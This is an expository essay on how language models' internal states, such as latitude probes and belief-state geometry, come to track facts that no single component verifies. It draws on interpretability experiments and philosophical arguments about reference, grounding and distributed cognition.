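# How AI systems' internal concepts track facts that no single component verifies

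## Internal states, facts and the missing verifier

Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing it is about. The word "Paris" refers to a city in France, and so does a street map of Paris, which can be right or wrong about where the streets run. Philosophers have long disagreed about how a physical state, in a brain or elsewhere, comes to be about something, and they now debate this about trained neural networks too. Researchers have found internal states in these networks that vary reliably with facts about the world, such as where a city is, which pieces are on a game board, and whether a sentence is true. Nobody programmed those states, and in most cases nothing in the training compared them with the facts.

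A state tracks a fact when it varies with the fact reliably enough that one could predict the fact from the state. Tracking is common and easy to achieve. Smoke tracks fire, but few people would say that smoke is about fire in the way a fire report is. Two puzzles about neural networks are how tracking arises when nothing checks it, and what more a tracking state would need in order to refer. Most of the evidence on both comes from large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

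### Layers, activations and training

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes this list as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so that inputs can be compared by how close together their points are. In Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, the list holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on model size.

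A feature is a property of the input or the world that the network encodes, often as a direction in this space. If latitude is such a feature, then the further an activation lies along the direction, the further north the city. Reading it off takes one line of arithmetic:

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the numbers in the activation. The w's are the same for every city and give the direction, and b is a constant. Any single unit may contribute very little to the sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that features are generally not neurons, and that researchers have to posit and discover them much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

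Language models get their weights mainly from next-token prediction. The model receives text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A loss function scores the error by comparing those probabilities with the token that did come next, and training adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context. Chatbots then go through fine-tuning, which is further training on judgements of their answers. These judgements come from human raters, automatic checks, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict how raters would score an answer.

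Researchers on this subject often use probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as latitude, from another model's activations. An intervention is a change to an activation in the middle of a computation, made to see how the output changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) explains that probes are usually linear, like the sum above, because a complicated probe might compute the property itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

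### Correlation, use and reference

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude on some of the places and tested it on the rest. With the largest model, the predictions reached an R² of 0.91, meaning they accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. The models had not been fine-tuned, so whatever the probe picked up came from next-token prediction alone.

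The result shows that some combination of numbers inside Llama-2 correlates with the latitude of the place whose name the model has just read.

A probe could score well even if the model doesn't use that combination, as Gurnee and Tegmark explain. Suppose the model had one feature for being in France, another for being in Kenya, and so on, and nothing else about position. A probe could assign each country's latitude to that country's feature and score well, but the geometry would be in the probe rather than the model. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the combination. Gurnee and Tegmark held single location-sensitive neurons at zero in the smallest Llama-2 model and looked for the passages where prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten of the worst-hit passages concerned climate or temperature. For another, the correct next word was "Europe" in half of them. In *More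 than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on spatial representations in two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and this affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that needs geographical information. These results are decent evidence that the models make some use of spatial representations, but weaker evidence of how much, since the ten worst cases for a neuron don't show how far the model relies on it elsewhere.

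Recent work still distinguishes between showing that a model encodes a fact and showing that the model uses it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model of routes through Manhattan recovers the coordinates of street intersections at an R² of 0.988. A probe on a network of the same design with random weights reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude, so some correlation appears even when the network is untrained. The paper does not claim that the model uses this encoding of coordinates, and its evidence of use comes from a different spatial state.

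A model could use an internal state that correlates with latitude without that state being about latitude. Suppose the model reads "Paris, Texas" and the state takes the value that normally goes with northern France. That value is an error if the state is about the town's latitude, but only an outlier if the state merely correlates with latitude. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from vision. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side for an object, yet their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the amount of information gives no basis for calling one person's states wrong.

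Correlation also doesn't determine which single thing a state is about. A state that correlates with latitude also correlates with climate, the length of a day in June, and what people tend to write about a place. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog or a horse in bad light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and is always right.

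### Where a check could happen

A verifier is anything that compares a state or an output with the fact itself. For example, an engineer can check a thermostat's reading against a good thermometer and adjust the thermostat until the two agree. It is hard to say where such a comparison would have taken place for the latitude state in a language model.

No single unit or layer checked the model's estimate of the city's latitude. A unit receives only numbers from other units, so it never gets an independent measurement of the latitude. The neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark singled out respond to location, which is different from checking an estimate of it.

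The loss function compares the model's probabilities with the next token of a document. If the document puts a town in the wrong country, the model lowers its loss by predicting the wrong country. Occasionally the next token is part of a coordinate, as in an encyclopedia entry, and then the loss comes close to checking the fact. Even then, it scores the model's output against something a person wrote, and the internal state changes only as a consequence.

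Fine-tuning introduces better candidates for the role of verifier. A rater who looks up a town before scoring an answer about it fully verifies that answer. But raters see the model's text, not its activations, and they may have to score answers they can't check. A reward model predicts what raters would approve of, so it has no more access to the town than the language model does. A program that runs the model's code and compares the result with the correct one is stricter than either, but it also judges the output and ignores the internal states that led to it.

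Some training documents state a city's latitude outright, but much of the information about latitude is scattered across texts that don't state it and whose writers had no interest in it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) studied static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words each word tends to appear near in a large body of text. Words with British spellings, such as "organising", have vectors closer to the names of places further east, while "dengue" and "mozambican" are closer to the names of places further south. Single words correlate with coordinates at up to 0.45, although none of them states a coordinate. Such vectors account for about half the variation in the coordinates of the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset.

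Fitting a probe does involve comparing the state with the fact. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted theirs to true coordinates from a database. But they did so after the model was trained and did not change it, so the probe cannot explain why the state tracks latitude.

### The symbol grounding problem

The suspicion that a system of this kind never connects to the world is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised it about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can read meaning into the symbols, but that meaning is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads.

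Harnad gives the example of a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which explains Chinese characters only with other Chinese characters. Learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would be difficult but might be possible, since cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language this way, with no other source of information, would be impossible. He argued that a purely symbolic program is in the same position, because it can only move from symbols to other symbols, on what he called a merry-go-round.

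Language models compute with lists of numbers rather than symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that these lists still face a version of the grounding problem. The numbers are not arbitrary in the way symbols are, because training gives words with similar uses similar lists. But this similarity is a relation between lists, and it does not obviously connect them to dogs or cities. Good performance does not settle the question either. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that learns the statistics of English by listening in on a telegraph cable between two islands. They expected it to fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, but one can still ask whether the answers are about coconuts.

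Discussion of the problem suffers from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate them as follows:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as the word "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept to perceptions and movements that the same system represents. "Football" might link to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick.
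- Relational grounding connects words to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they have understood one another.
- Epistemic grounding connects expressions to entries in a store of information. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by searching a base of medical rules and facts.

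Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding link representations to further representations. A database entry must already have a meaning before it can give meaning to anything else. Speakers must already have meanings to work with before they can agree on a shared one. Relations among words don't determine which of many coherent networks of words fits the actual world.

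Giving a chatbot a camera or a search engine does not by itself settle whether its states refer. Harnad's own remedy was sensorimotor grounding, which builds symbols up from sensory images and learned detectors of categories. Against it, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that learns to predict complete recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done. Its words would have rich links to sights and movements, yet it would have been trained only on recordings. Something else has to connect the states to what they refer to, and theories differ on whether that is a history of selection, a match of structure or a link through human speakers.

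Referential grounding is also a modest achievement, because a state can have content, or be about something, in a system that neither understands nor feels anything. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that having such content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The distinction between content and understanding goes back to Harnad, who asked how symbols inside a machine could be meaningful, whereas John Searle's Chinese Room argument, published ten years earlier, was about whether the machine understands.

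### Three criteria for representation

In machine learning, "representation" often means any intermediate activation whatever, which makes it trivial that networks have representations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out a more demanding notion that researchers can test. Take a network that performs some task and cut it at one layer. The part before the cut turns each input into an activation, and the part after the cut turns the activation into an output. The pattern of activations across the task's inputs represents a property if it meets three criteria:

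- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property of some input.

Harding includes the last criterion because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In one example, a model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word.

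Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the criteria as experimental tests. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information. If performance drops when researchers remove that information, this shows that the model uses it. To test for misrepresentation, they transplant the information from one input into the processing of another and check that the model becomes predictably more likely to treat the second input as having the property. For latitude, this would mean putting Oslo's value into the activation for Nairobi and checking whether the model then describes Nairobi as a northern city.

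Harding presents the criteria as components that many theories of representation share, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, though she allows that experimenters could treat them roughly that way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not accept the full list. It argues that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about what a model represents less general and so less explanatory. It also drops misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and that a list for diagnosing representations can do without the criterion. That may be right if the aim is only to find the states that function as representations inside a network. But the criterion is harder to give up when the question is reference, because the possibility of error distinguishes a state about a city's latitude from one that merely correlates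 with it.

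## Whether a fact must be held or checked in one place

A sceptic can turn the missing verifier into an argument that language models' internal states are not about the world at all:

1. A state refers to a fact only if some part of the system compares the state with the fact.
2. No part of a language model compares its internal states with facts about the world.
3. So no internal state of a language model refers to a fact about the world.

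The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is close to true of a language model on its own, since its units receive only numbers from other units. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise, which people tend to assume rather than defend.

The most similar recent argument is about belief. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argued that a system can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can update them in light of evidence from that world. He denied that a bare language model can do this, because it only predicts sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he accepted talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but still found it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive.

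Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein object in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that anyone who appeals to sequence prediction is inferring how a system works from its goal. A system whose goal is to predict text may track the truth as a means to that goal. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that models track facts, but our sceptic can grant that they do. The sceptic denies that tracking amounts to reference when nothing compares the concept with the fact.

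### The regress of comparers

Suppose engineers gave a language model a module that compares the model's internal state for Oslo's latitude with a second input and sends a signal when the two disagree. The second input has to be a reading, such as a satellite fix or a gazetteer entry, because it cannot be the latitude itself. The reading must also be about Oslo's latitude, or the module would be comparing the state with some other number.

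Under premise 1, the reading is about Oslo's latitude only if another part compares it with the latitude. That part needs its own reading of the latitude, which yet another part must check, and so on. If the series never ends, nothing refers to anything, not even human thoughts. If it ends, the last reading refers to the latitude without being compared with it, so premise 1 is false.

In his post *Teleosemantics!*, AI alignment theorist Abram Demski describes the same problem with a view he had long held, that beliefs are maps and the world is the territory. A map gets its meaning from the people who draw and read it, and they can give it meaning only because they already have beliefs. The analogy therefore suggests a homunculus, a little map-reader inside the head, who would need another map-reader inside his own. Demski avoids this regress by tying a symbol's meaning to what some process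 optimized it to reflect.

A comparing part that is only physically sensitive to a fact would not solve the disjunction problem, which the comparison was supposed to solve. A sceptic might propose such a part to stop the regress, since a float valve responds to the difference between the water level and a set height, and nobody thinks it contains a thought about water. But the part's reading varies with climate as well as latitude, so comparing a state with it does not determine which of the two the state is about.

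Sceptics have used a version of the regress against knowledge since antiquity. Immanuel Kant discussed it in his logic lectures, and a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled on his behalf sets it out. According to the argument, truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object, but I can compare my cognition with the object only by cognizing the object again. The handbook says the sceptics likened this to a man in court who calls a witness nobody knows, and the witness tries to prove himself credible by vouching for the man who called him. Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, reconstructs the conclusion as the claim that nobody can establish which cognitions are true, and argues that Kant rejected it because he thought one of the premises was false. The sceptical conclusion presupposes that cognitions have objects with which they agree or disagree. So even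 if we cannot compare a cognition with the fact, the result is doubt about knowledge, and that doubt makes sense only if cognitions already refer to objects.

### The Chinese Room

A thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) can also make Premise 1 seem plausible, because it describes a system with nobody inside who knows what its symbols mean. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside send in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules and sends back symbols that answer the questions as well as a native speaker would, but he doesn't know that they are answers and still understands no Chinese. He has everything a program could give a computer, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

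According to the systems reply, as Searle called it, the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender might say that his head now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only the rule that one squiggle follows another. He also said the systems reply begs the question, because its only evidence that the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and his example was meant to show that right answers are not enough.

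That charge seems fair, because good answers from a whole system don't show that it understands or that its states refer. But the story about memorizing the rules also has a gap, because it assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can. Parts of people do many things that the people cannot do or report. For example, a person's brainstem registers the tiny delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and the person turns toward the sound without knowing how long the delay was.

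The man's ignorance is even weaker evidence about whether the symbols refer to anything. A postal worker who forwards a sealed letter doesn't know what is in it, but the letter is still about something. The sceptic may answer that the letter and the symbols in the room both derive their meaning from whoever wrote them. That may be right, but it is an objection about where the meaning comes from, and adding a part that checks the symbols would not answer it.

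### A ship's position

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation on US Navy ships, described a system in which no single member works out the ship's position. Near land, a team of about five had to plot it every few minutes. In Blomberg's account in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, some members sighted landmarks through telescopic instruments and read off the direction, or bearing, of each. They reported the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who logged them. A plotter then drew the lines of sight on a chart, and the ship should have been where they crossed. Hutchins wrote that each step is trivial for the person who performs it, and that the steps, performed in the proper order, compute the position.

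Seifert and Hutchins write in *Learning from Error* that a bearing may be no more than three digits on a scale to the person who takes it. The plotter has to recover the direction the digits stand for. Yet the resulting mark on the chart is clearly about where the ship is, and if the mark is wrong, the ship may run aground.

The team checks the bearings against each other, because it has no separate way to know the ship's true position and compare the mark with it. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the plotter always draws three. They form a small triangle, which grows if one of the bearings is off. With a landmark two nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves the line by about 65 metres. Team members also watch one another's work, so the checking, like the computing, is spread over the team. Seifert and Hutchins found that although errors were surprisingly common, the teams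 caught and corrected nearly all of them.

Even the division of labour can arise without anyone having it in mind. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a chaotic period, the team settled into a stable new way of working. Hutchins argues that individuals produced this arrangement by adapting to what looked to them like local demands, and that it existed before any of them recognized it.

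This case carries over only partly to neural networks. Every member of the team is a person whose thoughts already refer to things, and the plotter knows what the mark is for, so the case can't show that reference arises from parts that don't themselves refer to anything. Philosophers also dispute whether such a team thinks. Blomberg reports that Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa see computation here but no cognition, and that Robert Rupert sees no explanatory gain in calling the team a cognitive system. The mark can be about the ship's position whichever side is right. The case does refute the assumption that a state about a fact needs one component that takes in the fact, works out the answer and checks it.

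### What checking adds

Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the computing but watches the process and the result. Seifert and Hutchins say that without the evaluator, the team would not reliably attend to how well the result fits the physical world. This is the sceptic's best evidence from the ships. But a ship without an evaluator still has a plotted position that is right or wrong. The evaluator makes a wrong position less likely to go unnoticed.

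So checking may matter for knowledge even if it doesn't matter for reference. On standard definitions, knowledge requires a true, justified belief, and a record of successful checks is an obvious source of justification, though not the only one. *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone may come to know something by seeing that it is so, without comparing the belief with anything. The entry suggests that people who demand a comparison may be confusing the requirements for knowing something with those for knowing that one knows it.

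The sceptic can still reasonably make two weaker claims. One is that a user has little reason to trust a model's answer about an obscure town if nobody has checked answers of that kind. The other is Shanahan's claim that belief requires an ability to revise in light of evidence. But a model's internal state could be about the town even if nobody had checked such answers and the model could not revise that state in response to evidence.

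### More features than neurons

Networks usually spread a feature over many neurons, as with latitude, so a model can have a state about proteins without any single neuron holding it. Networks also seem to pack more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Take a layer with only two neurons and three features: bridges, proteins and chess. The network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

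- bridges: (1, 0)
- proteins: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

When a text involves several features, their directions are added together. A feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activation's values, as with latitude. The feature's direction supplies the weights, and a negative sum counts as zero.

| Text is about | Activation | Bridges | Proteins | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
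| proteins | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bridges and proteins | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature can be read accurately, but two active features interfere so that each reads at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why real networks can still work despite interference. First, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so most pairs of features interfere only slightly. Second, most features are irrelevant to any given text, so few are active together. They add that superposition is a working hypothesis that could still be wrong.

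In the example, the first neuron has the value −0.5 for both proteins and chess, so its value alone can't show which of them the text is about. But the protein feature is a single direction, so it is compact when the layer is described by features, even though it is spread out when the layer is described by neurons. Researchers look for compact descriptions with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to mentions in several languages and to pictures. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate how reliably such features are the model's own.

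### One fact, several paths

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave evidence that facts are located fairly specifically in particular middle layers. Their method, causal tracing, starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The researchers add noise to the name so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restore the original activations one location at a time to see which ones recover it. Restoring activations had the strongest effect in middle layers at the last token of the name, especially in the feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately. The group then changed what a model said about a subject by editing the weights of one such sublayer. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers with the strongest tracing effects were often not the best ones to edit.

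Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a name before the model can give the answer. They first found where the processing can stop by copying the activation at the name's position from one layer into all the later layers and looking for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German".

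They then looked for layers that the model could do without. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel, which changes the answer to "English". They sent Merkel's activation through a chosen set of layers and fed activations from the Gates prompt to the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name. The search skipped as many layers as possible at each step until it had a minimal path. A second search let the path end later, to check for another route.

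They did this for 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The evidence for redundancy is strong in both models, but the evidence for skipping is much stronger in Qwen than in LLaMA, because two thirds of LLaMA's first paths skip nothing. For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also make a working path by joining the start of one path to the end of the other.

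The activation at the end of the path did not always contain the fact either. When the researchers supplied only that activation to the later layers and gave the earlier ones the Gates version, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, later tokens needed information from several points along the path. The researchers also looked for a stage at which the activation contained enough information to reconstruct the full name of the person or thing. They found one in only 12.9% of LLaMA's first paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, although another method might detect more.

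Hochman and colleagues note that they tried only some combinations of layers, so there may be more paths than they found. They also don't know whether a model ever uses the second path when nobody interferes with it, or whether the path is just a remnant of training. The depth of the second path depends on the method. When they replaced the Gates activations with less disruptive ones, the path ended around layer 18 in LLaMA rather than 14, although its length hardly changed.

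The conclusion that models store facts across multiple layers goes a little beyond the experiment. A layer can be necessary because it contributes part of the answer or because it puts the name into a form that a later layer can use. The paths show that retrieving a fact takes several steps, but they are weaker evidence about how the fact is distributed across the weights.

### What it means to locate a fact

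Some of the disagreement about where facts are comes from treating different questions as one:

- Where can a researcher read the fact? A probe might recover "German" from a few numbers in one layer, but the same information may be available elsewhere.
- Where does a change to the activations alter the answer? Causal tracing and the path experiments address this, and their results depend on how the researcher disrupts the model.
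- Which weights can a researcher edit to change the answer? A good edit also has to work when someone rephrases the question, and to leave other facts alone. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by disrupting a necessary step, wherever the fact itself is.

The weights retain what the model has learned about Merkel even while it processes a recipe, whereas an activation carries that information only when the text makes it relevant. The latitude state is an activation, so it can be right for one city and wrong for another.

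Reference need not depend on a single location, but anyone who says a state refers to something has to specify the state. It could be a direction across thousands of neurons or, where the last activation on a path isn't enough, a series of activations in several layers.

### Models with memory and tools

Identifying which state refers gets harder when the model is one part of a larger system. Shanahan describes the simplest case, a chatbot, as a bare model inside two loops. The inner loop repeatedly samples words from the model's probabilities to make a reply, and the outer loop alternates between the user's turns and the model's. Many current systems add retrieval, stored memory and tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time.

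An AI assistant might look up the latitude of Cape Town, save "33.9° S" in a notes file, and use the note a week later to plan a set of solar panels. The note is ordinary text that gets its meaning from the people who wrote the source, while the activation that forms when the model reads the note gets its role from the model's training. The plan to face the panels north depends on both, so there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them holds the fact. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories and functions.

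Hutchins, in Blomberg's reading, also offers a way to draw a system's boundaries, which is to place them where the density of interaction drops steeply. Inside a language model, each layer passes thousands of numbers per token to the next, while the model and a search tool exchange only text. By this standard, the model is one unit, and an assistant that combines it with the search tool is several. But Hutchins also let the boundary move with the task, so that a sailor and the scale of his instrument form one system while he reads a bearing.

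A larger system can check facts that the model alone cannot. Shanahan considered whether consulting Wikipedia might count as updating on evidence, and answered that this shifts the question from the model to the system around it, while the model itself gains no access to the world. This creates a problem for premise 1. Suppose someone adds a program that reads the model's latitude state through a probe and compares it with a database, but sends nothing back to the model. The assistant now has a part that compares the state with the fact. On the sceptic's view, the state could begin to refer when someone connects the program and stop when they disconnect it, although no number in the model has changed. It is hard to see how a later check that doesn't affect the state could settle what the state is about. A process that shaped the state during training is a better candidate, even if it never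 examined the state or the fact.

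## How training produces states that track what it never checks

Suppose someone has two coins, where one lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. She picks one at random, tosses it repeatedly, and records the results. A model has to predict each toss from the earlier ones, without being told which coin she picked.

Say the first three tosses are heads, heads, tails. The 0.8 coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Both coins were equally likely at the start, so the probability that she picked the 0.8 coin is now 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. Statisticians call this the posterior probability. The best forecast of heads weights each coin's chance of heads by the probability of that coin:

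(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

The loss function compares the forecast only with the next toss, and the average loss is lowest when the forecast is exactly 0.68. The best forecast f is related to the posterior p by f = 0.2 + 0.6p, so a model that gives the best forecast after every sequence must compute something that determines p. Training on forecasts alone therefore pushes the model to track the coin's identity, even though the loss never includes it.

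The model does not have to compute p itself. Here p depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up, so the model could keep a running count of that difference instead. Training constrains the information a state carries more than the form it takes. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds that some directions in a model's final activation may have no effect on its output, so even a perfect forecaster's activations can vary freely along them.

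### Belief states in transformers

When a fair coin is added to the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, the next forecast no longer determines the posterior. A model should forecast heads at 0.5 both when it assigns all its probability to the fair coin and when it splits its probability equally between the other two. If the toss comes up heads, the forecast should stay at 0.5 in the first case but rise to 0.68 in the second. A model that treated the two cases alike would predict this toss just as well but the next one less well. Because training scores every toss in the sequence, it also favours distinctions that matter only for later tosses.

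Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether real networks keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, and its attention mechanism lets each position use activations from earlier ones. The training sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step, with fixed probabilities. The two coins are a simple case in which the hidden state never changes.

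An ideal observer of such a process keeps a belief state, which is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When a token x arrives, the observer updates the list by this rule:

new belief = (old belief × T⁽ˣ⁾) / (sum of the entries in that product)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. For the two coins, a first head turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.1), and dividing by the sum gives (0.8, 0.2). A predictor therefore has to learn how the process works, which it stores in its weights, and infer the current hidden state anew for each sequence.

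One of the processes had three hidden states, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number activations to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on held-out data when they fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs, and it collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input. These two checks rule out the possibility that the map was flexible enough to produce the fractal from any data.

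Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the true belief states explained these much better (R² of 0.95) than distances between next-token forecasts did (0.31). So the network represented states differently even when they gave the same next-token forecast. The researchers found the full pattern only when they combined the activations of all layers, since the final layer can discard information that doesn't affect the next-token forecast.

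*Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends this work to interacting agents, points out that reinforcement learning researchers reached a similar idea when they defined a state by what it predicts rather than by a postulated hidden cause. On that definition, two histories put a predictor in the same state if they support the same forecasts of all future observations. This explains why prediction can lead a model to track a hidden cause but can't separate causes that never lead to different observations.

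These processes are much simpler than language, and nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got around this by adding a hidden state to text that a language model wrote. At every token, Jerpelea pushed the writing model's activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and the choice usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens before moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, without giving it the directions or the writing model's activations.

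A linear probe on this student model recovered the ideal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess at the current direction was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model and the ring. Another student learned from text in which the direction jumped at random among all eight, and a probe on it still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. So most of the tracking came from recognizing each direction's effect on the text, and knowledge of the ring added a little. The first student's arrangement of the eight directions is better evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea checked all 2,520 possible circular orders against the student's average activations, and the true order fitted best.

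Evidence from large pretrained models is more limited. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a language model reads a list of integers drawn from a distribution, its implicit beliefs about their mean and spread lie on smooth, curved surfaces in its activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for belief states without choosing the hidden variable in advance. It found only one group of features for which both the predictive test and the intervention supported the interpretation that they represent belief states. Belief states are therefore a plausible hypothesis for ordinary language, with a few supporting cases.

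### Three routes for the training signal

When a model has just read "Lagos", the city's latitude won't help it predict a next word like "is", but may help it predict "humid" twenty words later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can create a feature at a position where the feature doesn't help predict the next token.

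Training adjusts weights using the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Take the activation at one position i and one layer. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the forecast at position j, and ∇Lⱼ its gradient. Now compute the gradient again while treating the chosen activation as a constant, so that no signal can pass back through it, and call the result ∇L̄ⱼ. The difference between the two is the part of the signal that went through the activation. Rofin and colleagues use this to split the whole gradient into three parts:

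- Direct learning = ∇Lᵢ − ∇L̄ᵢ
- Pre-caching = the sum of (∇Lⱼ − ∇L̄ⱼ) over all later positions j
- Circuit sharing = the sum of ∇L̄ⱼ over all positions j

Direct learning rewards an activation for helping to predict the next token. Pre-caching, a term Wilson Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards it for helping to predict later tokens, since later positions can use it through attention. Circuit sharing happens because the network uses the same weights at every position. If computing a feature helps at position 40, training changes the weights accordingly, and the network then computes the feature at position 10 too, without any gradient passing through the activation there. These three parts add up exactly to the full gradient, so they cover every way that training can produce the feature.

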